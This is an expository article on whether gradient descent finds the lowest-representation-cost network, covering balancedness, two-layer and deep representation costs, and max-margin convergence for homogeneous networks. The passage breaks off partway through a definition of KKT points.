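# Does gradient descent find the cheapest network that fits the data? Representation cost and the results on homogeneous networks

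## Which of many perfect fits does training choose?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the function gives the right outputs on a set of examples. Most modern networks have far more weights than they need to do this, so many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly, and the resulting functions can give completely different outputs on all other inputs. In practice, training often ends at a function that generalises, meaning that it also gives the right outputs for inputs outside the training set.

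One proposed answer is that gradient descent, the standard training method, ends at the function that fits the data with the smallest weights, and that such functions generalise well. Mathematicians have proved parts of this for homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a positive number multiplies the output by a fixed power of that number. Other parts are false as usually stated, and several are still open.

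### Networks, losses and gradient descent

Most of the theorems concern ReLU networks. ReLU is short for "rectified linear unit", the function σ(z) = max{z, 0}, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones by zero. A ReLU network of depth L multiplies its input vector x by a matrix of weights W₁, applies σ to every entry of the result, multiplies by a second matrix, applies σ again, and carries on until a last matrix produces the output:

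f(x) = W_L σ(W_{L−1} ⋯ σ(W₁x))

Each entry of an intermediate vector is a neuron, with incoming weights from the previous layer and outgoing weights to the next. Practical networks usually add a trainable constant, called a bias, at each neuron, but the formula above omits these. The vector θ contains all the weights, and ‖θ‖ is its Euclidean length.

The training loss measures how badly the network does on the examples. For real-valued labels (regression), the usual loss is the average squared error. For two classes, labeled +1 and −1, it is usually the logistic loss, the average of log(1 + e^(−y·f(x))) over the examples. The squared error can reach zero, at which point the weights stop moving. The logistic loss approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit, so the weights keep growing and at best only their direction converges.

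Gradient descent starts from initial weights θ, normally small random numbers, and repeats the update θ ← θ − η∇ℒ(θ). The gradient ∇ℒ(θ) points in the direction in which the loss ℒ rises fastest, and η is the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few randomly drawn examples at each step. Theorists mostly study gradient flow, the limit of infinitely small steps, because a smooth path is easier to analyze than a sequence of jumps. Gradient flow follows the differential equation dθ/dt = −∇ℒ(θ).

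A network is overparameterised if it has enough parameters to fit its training data exactly in many different ways. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (Bartolomaeus and Rauhut, 2026) uses the common shorthand "more parameters than training data". Every perfect fit has the same loss, so the loss alone cannot determine which one training reaches. Implicit bias is a training method's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others when no penalty term in the loss favours them.

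### Why the number of weights explains so little

Classical learning theory explains generalisation by limits on the class of functions a method can return. If that class is too inflexible to fit arbitrary labels, a good fit to the training data is evidence of a real pattern. For neural networks, this flexibility, or capacity, grows with the number of weights.

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained the same networks on pictures with their true labels and with random labels. The pictures came from CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes. One of the networks, a reduced version of the image classifier Inception, had 1,649,402 weights, about 33 for every training picture. It reached 100% accuracy on the training pictures both times. On new pictures it scored 85.75% after training with the true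 labels and 9.78% with the random ones, about what guessing among ten classes would give.

Both runs used the same architecture, optimiser and optimiser settings, so none of these can explain the difference by itself. Explicit penalties also contributed little to the accuracy. Training without any gave 85.75%, and adding weight decay (a penalty on ‖θ‖²) and randomly cropped copies of the pictures raised this to 89.05%.

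The random labels rule out one way to rescue the classical account, which is to suppose that training only ever reaches a small and simple part of the huge class of functions the architecture can express. As *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains, if the reachable class were that small, training on random labels would have left many training errors, and it left none. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n points in d dimensions. For CIFAR10, with pictures cropped to 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth as many as the Inception network had.

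So a network that generalised well could equally have memorised noise. The experiment does not explain why training on the true labels led to a good fit when bad ones were available.

### One equation, two unknowns

There is a case in which the smallest-weights explanation is exactly right about where training ends, and it is small enough to work by hand. Take a linear model with two weights and a single training example, the input x = (1, 2) with label 5. The model predicts w₁ + 2w₂, so it fits the example whenever

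w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

The solutions form a line through (5, 0), (3, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 3). On the new input (1, 0), these four models predict 5, 3, 1 and −1, so the prediction depends heavily on which solution training finds.

With the loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)², the gradient is (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) times the vector (1, 2), so every update is a multiple of (1, 2). Weights that start at (0, 0) can therefore only move along the line through (0, 0) and (1, 2), which meets the line of solutions only at (1, 2). With step size 0.1, the weights go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), and each step halves the remaining distance to (1, 2).

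That end point is also the shortest solution. Every solution has the form (1, 2) + s(2, −1) for some number s. These two vectors are perpendicular, so the solution's squared length is 5 + 5s², which has its minimum of 5 at s = 0. The solutions (3, 1) and (5, 0) have squared lengths 10 and 25.

The same argument works for any number of examples. Each update is a combination of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero never leave the span of the data, and the span contains exactly one perfect fit, the minimum-norm one. Zhang and colleagues used this to show that SGD has an implicit bias in linear models too. The result depends on starting at zero. If training starts at (2, −1), where the prediction is also 0, the updates are the same as before but training ends at (3, 1). In general, as Vardi (2022) recounts in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, gradient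 flow on linear least squares ends at the solution nearest its starting point, which is the minimum-norm solution when that point is zero.

Even here, the norm of the weights is by itself a poor measure of how well a fit predicts. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, Zhang and colleagues found that the minimum-norm fit had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they passed the images through a wavelet transform, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. The two fits use different descriptions of the same images, so the comparison does not refute the idea that the smallest fit is a good choice once the description is fixed.

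### Homogeneity and balancedness

In the linear model, each function corresponds to a single setting of the weights, but in networks with two or more layers, many settings compute the same function, and some of them are much larger than others.

For c > 0, the ReLU satisfies σ(cz) = cσ(z). Multiplying every weight in a bias-free ReLU network with L weight matrices by c therefore multiplies the output by c^L, since each matrix contributes a factor of c. Such a network is homogeneous of order L. For example, doubling all the weights of a three-layer network multiplies its output by 8 without changing its predicted classes. Vardi notes that networks with convolutional layers or with bias terms in the first hidden layer are still homogeneous. Bias terms in later layers break homogeneity, and so do skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If a two-layer network has a bias b on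 its output, for example, multiplying all the parameters by c multiplies b by c but the rest of the output by c².

The scaling also works inside a single neuron. Take a neuron with one incoming weight w and one outgoing weight a, which adds aσ(wx) to the output. The settings w = 1, a = 4 and w = 2, a = 2 both compute 4σ(x), but w² + a² is 17 for the first and 8 for the second. The even split gives the smallest possible sum, but the loss is the same for both settings, so gradient descent might leave the weights much larger than necessary.

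Du, Hu and Lee (2018), in *Algorithmic Regularization in Learning Deep Homogeneous Models*, showed that gradient flow does not do this if it starts small. For a two-layer network f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x) the proof takes a few lines. Let rᵢ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output on example i. By the chain rule, gradient flow moves the weights of neuron j according to

daⱼ/dt = −Σᵢ rᵢ σ(wⱼ·xᵢ)

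dwⱼ/dt = −Σᵢ rᵢ aⱼ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ) xᵢ

Multiply the first equation by 2aⱼ, and take the inner product of the second with 2wⱼ:

d(aⱼ²)/dt = −2 Σᵢ rᵢ aⱼ σ(wⱼ·xᵢ)

d‖wⱼ‖²/dt = −2 Σᵢ rᵢ aⱼ σ′(wⱼ·xᵢ)(wⱼ·xᵢ)

The slope of the ReLU is 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z, so σ′(z)z = σ(z), and the two right-hand sides are equal. Therefore ‖wⱼ‖² − aⱼ² never changes during training, a property called balancedness. The loss enters only through the rᵢ, which cancel, so the result holds for any differentiable loss. Du and colleagues prove the same result for every neuron in a ReLU network of any depth, and a layer-by-layer version for convolutional networks.

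If the weights start close to zero, the difference starts close to zero and stays there, however large the weights become. In practice, gradient descent takes steps of finite size, so the difference can drift. Du and colleagues bound the drift only for the simpler problem of factoring a matrix into two, with step sizes that shrink over time.

Balancedness means each neuron has the smallest weights that compute its own function, but it doesn't determine which neurons the network ends up with. For example, a network can compute σ(x) as 10σ(x) − 9σ(x), with one neuron for each term. If both neurons are balanced, the total squared norm is 20 + 18 = 38. A single neuron with w = a = 1 computes the same function with a squared norm of 2.

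### The hypothesis in four steps

The representation cost of a function is the smallest ‖θ‖² with which a given architecture can compute it. The hypothesis is that gradient descent from small initial weights finds the perfect fit with the lowest representation cost, and that this is why overparameterised networks generalise.

For classification, the hypothesis needs a fixed scale, because doubling the weights of a homogeneous network doesn't change the classes it predicts. The standard way to fix the scale is to pose the minimum-norm problem, which minimises ½‖θ‖² subject to y·f(x) ≥ 1 on every training example. The logistic loss makes the weights grow without bound, so we compare their direction with that of a solution to this problem. The hypothesis then consists of four claims.

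1. *Training converges to a KKT point of the minimum-norm problem.* A KKT point is the counterpart, for a problem with constraints, of a point where the gradient vanishes. For gradient flow on homogeneous networks with the logistic loss this is a theorem of Lyu and Li and of Ji and Telgarsky, which *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) restates for two-layer ReLU networks. It applies once training has made the loss small enough.

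2. *That KKT point is a global minimum.* In linear least squares nothing further was needed here, because the span of the data contains only one perfect fit. For networks the minimum-norm problem is not convex, and Vardi stresses that a KKT point may fail to be even a local minimum.

3. *The same holds for other losses, architectures and optimisers, and for training that stops after a finite time.* Regression is already a problem. According to *Mildly Overparameterized ReLU Networks on Orthogonal Data* (2026), gradient flow from vanishingly small weights can miss the minimum-norm interpolator when the network is only moderately wide, though the norm it reaches is within a constant factor of the minimum. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) still calls implicit bias in nonlinear models "a significant challenge".

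4. *Low cost means simple in a sense that matters.* Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that this is where the explanation has a gap. Classical theorems connect generalisation to the simplicity of a class of functions, whereas a low norm is a property of one function, and they know of no comparable theorem for that. At the ambitious end, Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, proposes that networks implement a "computational Occam's razor" and find nearly the simplest algorithm that fits the data, using a different measure of weight size from ‖θ‖². He leaves a proof that gradient descent gets there as a future goal. The LessWrong essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* makes a broader version of the claim, about simple programs in general, and concedes that the machine-learning field at large does not accept it.

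One of these claims can be false while the other is true. Training could find the function with the lowest representation cost every time, even if representation cost had little to do with generalisation. It is also possible that functions with low representation cost generalise very well but training regularly stops at ones where it is higher.

Some papers nevertheless treat the link between training and representation cost as settled. Jacot, Golikov and colleagues (2022), in *Feature Learning in L2-regularized DNNs*, write that the implicit bias of gradient descent on losses such as cross-entropy (the logistic loss and its extension to many classes) is "essentially the same" as the bias from an explicit penalty on ‖θ‖². Jacot (2023), in *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, writes without stating conditions that the representation cost "also describes the implicit bias" of networks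 trained with cross-entropy. The works he cites for this cover linear models and infinitely wide two-layer networks. For an ordinary deep ReLU network, the general theorem guarantees only a KKT point, but the remark requires a global minimum. Little in either paper depends on the link, since their main results concern networks trained with the explicit penalty, where the representation cost enters by definition. But a reader who accepts the remark will think those results also describe networks trained without the penalty.

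## Representation cost: the smallest weights that compute a function

Write f_θ for the function that a network computes with weights θ. In symbols, the representation cost is

R(f) = min { ‖θ‖² : f_θ = f }

and it is infinite if no weights compute f. The cost depends on the architecture as well as on the function, so a function that is cheap for one network can be expensive or impossible for another.

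### From weights to functions

Suppose we train with an explicit penalty, minimising C(f_θ) + λ‖θ‖². Here C measures how badly the function fits the data, and λ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Jacot uses the identity

min over θ of [C(f_θ) + λ‖θ‖²] = min over f of [C(f) + λR(f)].

The proof groups the weight settings by the function they compute. Within a group, C(f_θ) is constant, so the smallest-norm member is best, with value C(f) + λR(f). Minimising over the groups then gives the right-hand side. This holds even if C is not convex and the network is not homogeneous. The same argument works with constraints in place of C, so the minimum-norm problem for classification amounts to minimising ½R(f) under the same constraints.

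A penalty on the weights therefore imposes the penalty R on functions. But the identity only relates the global minima of the two problems. Gradient descent updates θ, and a local minimum where it stops need not correspond to even a local minimum of the right-hand side.

A trained network can have larger weights than the cheapest perfect fit for two reasons, which are easy to confuse. If f* is the interpolator with the lowest cost, then

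‖θ‖² − R(f*) = [‖θ‖² − R(f_θ)] + [R(f_θ) − R(f*)].

The first bracket measures how much larger the network's weights are than its function needs. The second is positive when that function has a higher representation cost than another function that fits the data perfectly. Only the second bracket makes a difference to the predictions. Balancedness removes part of the excess in the first bracket but does not affect the second.

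### The cost of a two-layer ReLU network

For two layers we can work out the cost almost completely. Let the network have biases:

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ) + c

Papers on this case usually halve the squared norm and leave out the biases. Halving doesn't change which function has the lowest cost, but leaving out the biases can. The resulting cost, R₂(f), is the minimum of ½Σⱼ(aⱼ² + ‖wⱼ‖²) over all networks that compute f.

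If we multiply wⱼ and bⱼ by some t > 0 and divide aⱼ by t, neither the function nor the product |aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ changes. Because (|aⱼ| − ‖wⱼ‖)² can't be negative,

½(aⱼ² + ‖wⱼ‖²) ≥ |aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖.

This is the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The two sides are equal for the even split |aⱼ| = ‖wⱼ‖, which every neuron that contributes to the output can reach by rescaling. So

R₂(f) = min Σⱼ |aⱼ|‖wⱼ‖.

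We can also rescale every neuron so that ‖wⱼ‖ = 1, which leaves Σⱼ|aⱼ|. The penalty on squared weights then becomes a penalty on absolute values, the ℓ₁ norm that statisticians use to get solutions with few nonzero terms.

In *How do infinite width bounded norm networks look in function space?* (2019), Savarese, Evron and colleagues used this step, which they credit to Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro, to find an exact formula for the representation cost of networks with one input. They allow any number of neurons and extend the representation cost to functions that finite networks can only approximate, such as smooth curves. The unlimited width matters little in practice, because N + 1 neurons are enough to reach a minimum of the penalised loss on N examples.

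With one input and wⱼ = ±1, each neuron is a ramp, flat on one side of its threshold and sloping on the other. At the threshold it changes the slope of f by aⱼ. Changes at the same place can cancel, so Σ|aⱼ| is at least ∫|f''|, the total amount by which the slope of f changes. (At a kink, f'' has a spike whose area is the change in slope.)

A second lower bound comes from the two ends. Far to the right only the neurons with wⱼ = +1 are active, so f'(+∞) is the sum of their aⱼ. Far to the left only the others are active, and f'(−∞) is minus the sum of theirs. Adding the two slopes gives a sum of all the aⱼ with some signs flipped, and its size can't exceed Σ|aⱼ|. Savarese and colleagues proved that the larger of the two bounds is the exact cost:

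R₂(f) = max( ∫|f''(x)| dx, |f'(−∞) + f'(+∞)| )

The second term matters for functions that are nearly straight. The function f(x) = x has no kinks, but its representation cost is 2 because the network has to compute it as σ(x) − σ(−x).

Leaving the biases out of the penalty is essential here, because it lets a neuron put its kink anywhere without changing the representation cost. *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models* (2023) points out that if the biases were penalized, shifting a function sideways would change its representation cost. The theorems about training without a penalty use the norm of all the trained parameters, including biases, so this formula is close but not identical to the quantity in those theorems.

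### Three data points

The function 1 − σ(1 − x) fits the examples (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 1). Its slope is 1 up to x = 1 and 0 afterwards. The slope changes once, by 1, and the end slopes add up to 1, so the representation cost is 1. No function that fits these examples has a lower representation cost. Any such function has an average slope of 1 between the first two points and 0 between the last two, so its slope must change by at least 1 in total.

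Another interpolator is flat up to 0.5, then has slope 2 up to 1, then is flat again. Its slope changes by 2 twice, so its representation cost is 4. The table compares these two networks with a wasteful version of the first. The neurons are balanced in all three.

| Network | Half its squared norm | R₂ of its function | Prediction at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − σ(1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 − 2.5σ(1 − x) + 1.5σ(1 − x) | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
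| 2σ(x − 0.5) − 2σ(x − 1) | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The last two networks have the same norm, but only one computes the same function as the smallest-norm network that fits the data. So a large norm after training doesn't by itself show that training failed to find the function with the lowest representation cost.

Minimizing representation cost also determines the function's values outside the range of the data. A function that connects the same points but stays flat to the left of 0 has an extra kink and a cost of 2. The function with the lowest cost keeps the same slope to the left of 0 and predicts −1 at x = −1.

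Savarese and colleagues proved that joining the data points with straight lines, with suitable slopes at the two ends, always gives a fit with the lowest possible representation cost. In the example above it is the only such fit, but often there are others. For the points (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 3), the joined lines have two kinks of size 1, so their cost is 2. The single neuron 2σ(x − 1.5) also fits all four points with a cost of 2, but at x = 1.5 it predicts 0, while the joined lines predict 0.5. A curve whose slope rises smoothly from 0 to 2 between x = 1 and x = 2 can also fit the points with the same cost.

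Ties like this occur in experiments. Savarese and colleagues trained networks of 20 and 100 neurons on the same ten points, with a small penalty on the weights. Both reached the lowest possible cost, 4.35, but computed different functions. So even if training always minimised R₂, we would not always know which function it would return. Penalising the biases as well makes the lowest-cost fit unique for functions of one input, according to *ReLU Neural Networks with Linear Layers are Biased Towards Single- and Multi-Index Models*.

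### Several inputs

With d inputs, a neuron bends the function along a whole hyperplane w·x = b, which for two inputs is a line. Ongie, Soudry and colleagues (2019), in *A Function Space View of Bounded Norm Infinite Width ReLU Nets*, found the cost by adding up the bending hyperplane by hyperplane. Their tool is the Radon transform ℛ, which takes a function and returns its integral over every hyperplane. Computed tomography relies on the same transform to rebuild an image of the body from X-rays. To get rid of the second term in the one-input formula, they give the network an extra linear unit whose weights carry no penalty. For smooth functions and odd d, the cost is then, up to a constant factor,

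‖ℛ{Δ^((d+1)/2) f}‖₁

where Δ is the Laplacian, the sum of the second derivatives in each direction. One power of Δ locates the bending, and ℛ adds it up along each hyperplane. The other (d−1)/2 powers undo the blurring that this adding-up causes, and the norm sums the absolute values over all hyperplanes. With one input a hyperplane is a single point, and what remains is ∫|f''|. A more abstract definition covers even d and functions with kinks.

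The extra derivatives can make the cost infinite. Every function of one input with finitely many kinks has a finite cost, but Ongie and colleagues showed that with two or more inputs, a typical piecewise linear function that vanishes outside a bounded region has infinite cost for a two-layer network, however many neurons it has. One example is the pyramid max{0, 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|}, which *Representation Costs in Data Science* (Ongie and Parhi, 2026) uses to compare depths. The pyramid's edges stop at its base, whereas the crease a neuron makes extends forever. A three-layer network can compute the pyramid with nine weights of ±1, giving a squared norm of 9, excluding biases.

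Ongie and colleagues proved that a smooth function has finite representation cost whenever the absolute values of all its derivatives up to order d + 1 have finite integrals, a condition that gets stricter as d grows. For a bump of fixed height, the cost grows as 1/ε when its radius ε shrinks. They also proved that no kernel method, a classical kind of learning with fixed features, has this cost as its norm.

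### Linear networks with many layers

Depth changes the cost even when it adds no new functions. A deep linear network multiplies L weight matrices together with no ReLU between them, so it can only compute linear functions f(x) = Ax. The simplest case is a chain of L single weights whose product is s. The inequality between the means, now for L numbers, gives

w₁² + ⋯ + w_L² ≥ L|s|^(2/L),

with equality when the weights all have the same size. Jacot (2022), in *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks*, gives the general formulas. If the layers are fully connected,

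R(A) = L Σᵢ sᵢ^(2/L),

where the sᵢ are the singular values of A, the factors by which A stretches space along a set of perpendicular directions. If every matrix is diagonal, so that each input passes through its own chain of weights, a function with coefficients v₁, …, v_d costs

R(v) = L Σᵢ |vᵢ|^(2/L).

The first sum is a power of the Schatten-(2/L) quasi-norm, and the second is a power of the ℓ_{2/L} quasi-norm. When L > 2, these are quasi-norms rather than norms because the triangle inequality fails.

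In the earlier example, w₁ + 2w₂ = 5, the solution with the lowest representation cost depends on the architecture. In a fully connected linear network with one output, A has a single row, and its only singular value is the length of that row. The lowest-cost solution is therefore the shortest one, (1, 2), at every depth. In a diagonal network with two layers, (1, 2) has a representation cost of 2(1 + 2) = 6, while (0, 2.5) has a cost of 5. For diagonal networks of depth two or more, (0, 2.5) is always the lowest-cost solution. Both architectures can compute the same functions, but on the new input (1, 0) the lowest-cost fully connected network predicts 1 and the lowest-cost diagonal network predicts 0.

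As L grows, s^(2/L) approaches 1 for every s > 0, so R(A)/L approaches the number of nonzero singular values, which is the rank of A. When L = 2, R(A)/L is 4 for a matrix with singular values 2 and 2, and 5 for one with singular values 5 and 0. When L = 4, the values are 2.83 and 2.24, so the rank-one matrix now has the lower representation cost.

Adding linear layers to a network with one ReLU layer has a similar effect. For several inputs, *The Role of Linear Layers in Nonlinear Interpolating Networks* (2022) derives a cost that contains a Schatten quasi-norm of the ReLU layer's incoming weights, with exponent 2/(L−1). This lowers the relative cost of functions that vary in only a few directions. With one input there is only one direction, and the new cost is R₂(f)^(2/L). This ranks functions in the same order as R₂(f), so the lowest-cost fits stay the same.

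### Very deep ReLU networks

Nobody has an explicit formula for the cost in deep ReLU networks. Jacot instead studied the limit of R(f)/L as the depth L grows, and found that it lies between two notions of rank for nonlinear functions.

The bottleneck rank is the smallest k such that we can compute f by first reducing the input to k numbers and then computing the output from those, with both steps piecewise linear. The Jacobian rank is the largest rank, over all inputs, of the matrix of partial derivatives of f. For any piecewise linear f on a bounded set of inputs,

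Jacobian rank ≤ lim R(f)/L ≤ bottleneck rank.

The upper bound comes from constructing a network whose first few layers reduce the input to k numbers, whose last few compute the output, and whose middle layers copy the k numbers unchanged. A copying layer needs k weights equal to 1, so it adds k to the squared norm. When L is large, nearly all the layers are copying layers. For the lower bound, a ReLU network is a product of matrices near almost any input, so the representation cost of a deep linear network gives a bound.

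The two ranks agree for every function that we can turn into a linear map by invertible piecewise linear changes to its input and output. They differ, for example, for the function that clips each coordinate to the range from −1 to 1, when its inputs form a square ring, the points with both coordinates between −2 and 2 but outside the inner square from −1 to 1. This function maps the ring onto the outline of the inner square, which is one-dimensional, so the Jacobian rank is 1. But the outline is a closed loop, and any continuous map from a closed loop to a single number gives two of its points the same value, so the bottleneck rank is 2. Jacot conjectures that the limit always equals the bottleneck rank, and Ongie and Parhi still list this as open. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (2025) proves the same two bounds for infinitely deep networks with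 skip connections, in a limit where a parameter λ also goes to zero.

Favoring low rank becomes a problem at great depth. In a linear model, a matrix of too low a rank usually can't fit the data, but a nonlinear function of bottleneck rank 1 can fit any finite training set. It can project the inputs onto a line so that no two land on the same point, then map each point to its label. Jacot proved that the fits with the lowest representation cost in a very deep network are therefore close to rank 1, even when a function of higher rank generated the data.

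More data pushes this problem to greater depths. In *Bottleneck Structure in Learned Features*, Jacot expands the cost as

R(f) = L·R⁽⁰⁾(f) + R⁽¹⁾(f) + …

where R⁽⁰⁾ is the limiting rank and R⁽¹⁾ measures how irregular the function is. If the true function has rank k, a fit of rank 1 has to thread a curve through N outputs scattered over k dimensions, and its R⁽¹⁾ grows like 2(1 − 1/k) log N. A fit of rank k pays (k − 1)L more in the first term. Ignoring constants, the rank-1 fit becomes the cheaper one when L exceeds about (2/k) log N.

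Beyond that depth, the interpolator with the lowest representation cost is a contorted curve through the data. There is little reason to expect it to generalise, which counts against the idea that the lowest cost always means good predictions. Jacot reports never seeing training reach such a fit, even with an explicit penalty. His networks may have been too shallow for it to have the lowest cost, or training may have failed to find it. He suggests that these minima may also be very narrow.

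### When a cheapest function exists, and when the cost is not convex

Several of these arguments use limits of networks, and it isn't obvious that a minimum is preserved in the limit. ReLU networks compute only piecewise linear functions, but a sequence of these functions can converge to a smooth curve. Ongie and Parhi include all limits whose representation cost stays finite, and assign each the lowest representation cost at which networks can approach it. They study training with an explicit penalty and make no assumption about the optimiser.

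They prove that a cheapest function exists under three conditions:

- A bound on the cost must also bound the function, except along a finite number of directions that are free of charge.
- The training inputs must pin down the free directions.
- The loss must grow without limit whenever the outputs do.

In a deep ReLU network with free biases, a constant is the only function that can always be added to the output without changing the representation cost, and one training example is enough to determine it. In a two-layer network with a free linear unit, any linear function plus a constant can be added this way. The inputs must then determine such a function uniquely, which takes at least d + 1 of them. The squared error meets the third condition, but the logistic loss does not. For example, if every training label is +1, raising the free output bias always lowers the logistic loss without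 increasing the representation cost, so there is no minimum.

Once the limits are included, the identity between the weight problem and the function problem also needs a new proof. Ongie and Parhi show that the two problems have the same lowest value for every continuous loss. For ReLU networks, the lowest values also agree for exact interpolation. Weights that solve the weight problem always give a function that solves the function problem. A solution to the function problem comes from weights that solve the weight problem only if a network can compute that function exactly and at its stated cost.

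For a fully connected ReLU network of any depth and N examples, hidden layers of N² neurons are enough to contain a solution. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR10, that is 2.5 billion neurons per layer, far wider than any practical network. N² is an upper bound on the width needed. Jacot, who works with the similar bound N(N + 1), notes that much smaller widths can be enough in practice. Still, the theorem leaves open whether a network of ordinary width can reach the function with the lowest representation cost.

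The main new result is that depth destroys convexity. In a two-layer network, the average of two functions never costs more than the average of their costs. Ongie and Parhi prove that this fails for every L > 2 if the network has at least two inputs and two outputs. Here is a small case. Count the cost as the squared norm of the weights divided by L, without biases. The functions (σ(x₁), 0) and (0, σ(x₂)) each need one weight of 1 in every layer, so each costs 1. Their average is (½σ(x₁), ½σ(x₂)). Where both inputs are positive, the Jacobian of the average has singular values ½ and ½. Ongie and Parhi prove that the product of the two largest singular values is at most (R/2)^L, where R is the cost. Here the product is ¼, so

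R ≥ 2/4^(1/L).

That is 1 for two layers, 1.26 for three and 1.41 for four. Running the two halves side by side achieves the bound. ChatGPT-5.6 Sol Pro supplied the first proof of the general result, and Ongie and Parhi then rewrote the proof with help from Claude Fable 5.

The cost of a sum of two functions is still at most the sum of their costs, because a network can run two smaller ones in parallel and add their outputs. Ongie and Parhi leave open whether some ordinary norm is equivalent to the deep cost. Their result also doesn't cover networks with a single output, such as a classifier for two classes.

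Where the representation cost isn't convex, we lose a guarantee that two-layer networks have. If the loss and the representation cost are both convex in the function, every local minimum over functions is a global one, so any difficulty in training comes from how the weights represent the function. Without convexity, even a method that could adjust the function directly in small steps might stop at a function whose representation cost isn't the lowest.

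## What is proved for homogeneous networks

A general theorem describes the direction in which the weights grow when gradient flow trains a homogeneous network with the logistic loss. It extends an earlier result for linear classifiers, and that result has a stronger conclusion and a proof that is easier to follow.

### Linear classifiers

A linear classifier computes f(x) = w·x and predicts the class from the sign of the result. Suppose the training data are separable, meaning that some w gives every example the right sign. To shorten the formulas, we replace each input labeled −1 by its negative, so that every label becomes +1. Making a separating w longer always lowers the loss, so no finite w minimises it. There are usually infinitely many separating directions, and the loss tends to zero along each.

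Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent still approaches one particular direction. From any starting point, and with any small enough step size,

w(t) = ŵ log t + r(t)

where t counts the steps and ŵ is the shortest vector with w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every example. The remainder r(t) grows no faster than log log t, and for almost every dataset it stays bounded. The direction w/‖w‖ therefore tends to that of ŵ. This is the maximum-margin separator, the boundary through the origin that lies as far as possible from the nearest example.

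Take the three inputs (0.5, 1.5), (1.5, 0.5) and (3, 1), all labeled +1. Here ŵ = (0.5, 0.5), which gives them scores of 1, 1 and 2. For large scores the logistic loss is almost equal to the exponential loss e^(−w·x), whose downhill direction is

Σᵢ e^(−w·xᵢ) xᵢ.

At w = (0, 0) the three inputs have equal weight, so the first step goes in the direction (5, 3). This direction already separates the data, with the nearest example 1.20 from the boundary, while the largest possible distance is 1.41. Once w has reached about (5, 5), the scores are 10, 10 and 20, and the third input has e^10 ≈ 22,000 times less weight than each of the other two. From then on, the updates are almost exactly combinations of the two inputs nearest the boundary, the support vectors. As w grows, these updates outweigh the earlier ones, so the limiting direction is also a combination of the support vectors with non-negative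 coefficients. In the example, ŵ = ¼(0.5, 1.5) + ¼(1.5, 0.5).

The starting point loses its influence in the same way. In the earlier regression example, with the single input (1, 2), training from (2, −1) ended at (3, 1) because the updates never changed the part of w perpendicular to the input. With the exponential loss that part doesn't change either, but the other part grows forever. Gradient flow gives

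w(t) = (2, −1) + ⅕ log(1 + 5t) · (1, 2).

The angle between w and the maximum-margin direction (1, 2) is about 30° at t = 10³, 18° at t = 10⁶ and 10° at t = 10¹². Soudry and colleagues show that this slow convergence is typical. The loss falls like 1/t, but the distance to the maximum-margin direction shrinks only like 1/log t.

They also trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10, which their theorem doesn't cover. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training set), the average training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the norm of the last layer rose from 13.6 to 27.5. The error on held-out pictures fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the loss on them rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Larger weights increase the loss on pictures the network still gets wrong, so the average loss can rise while the number of mistakes falls. Most of the drop in held-out error came before the network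 had fitted all its training data. At epoch 400, the held-out error was already 9.1% and the training error was still 0.07%.

### The largest margin and the smallest norm

For a network, let qᵢ(θ) = yᵢf_θ(xᵢ) be the score of the correct class on example i, and let q_min be the smallest of these scores. By homogeneity, q_min scales with ‖θ‖^L, and the normalised margin divides this factor out:

γ(θ) = q_min(θ) / ‖θ‖^L

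It depends only on the direction of θ, and it is positive exactly when the network classifies every training example correctly.

Maximising the normalised margin is the same task as solving the minimum-norm problem. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, give a short proof. Fix a direction with a positive margin and ask how far we can shrink the weights along it. The vector cθ satisfies the constraints when c^L q_min(θ) ≥ 1, so the smallest allowed factor is c = q_min(θ)^(−1/L). At that length,

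½‖cθ‖² = ½ γ(θ)^(−2/L).

A larger margin makes the right-hand side smaller, so the direction with the largest normalised margin also meets the constraints with the smallest weights. In the linear example, L = 1 and γ = √2, so the formula gives ¼, which equals ½‖(0.5, 0.5)‖².

The normalised margin of a linear classifier is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. For a deeper network, it is a ratio between outputs and weights, which can be quite different from that distance. Lyu and Li point out that in a fully connected ReLU network, the normalised margin is only a lower bound on the distance.

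### KKT points

A KKT point of the minimum-norm problem is a weight vector θ that satisfies every constraint qᵢ(θ) ≥ 1 and for which there are numbers λ₁, …, λ_N, called multipliers, with these properties:

- Stationarity: θ = Σᵢ λᵢ ∇qᵢ(θ).
- Non-negative multipliers: λᵢ ≥ 0 for every example.
- Complementary slackness: λᵢ = 0 whenever qᵢ(θ) > 1.

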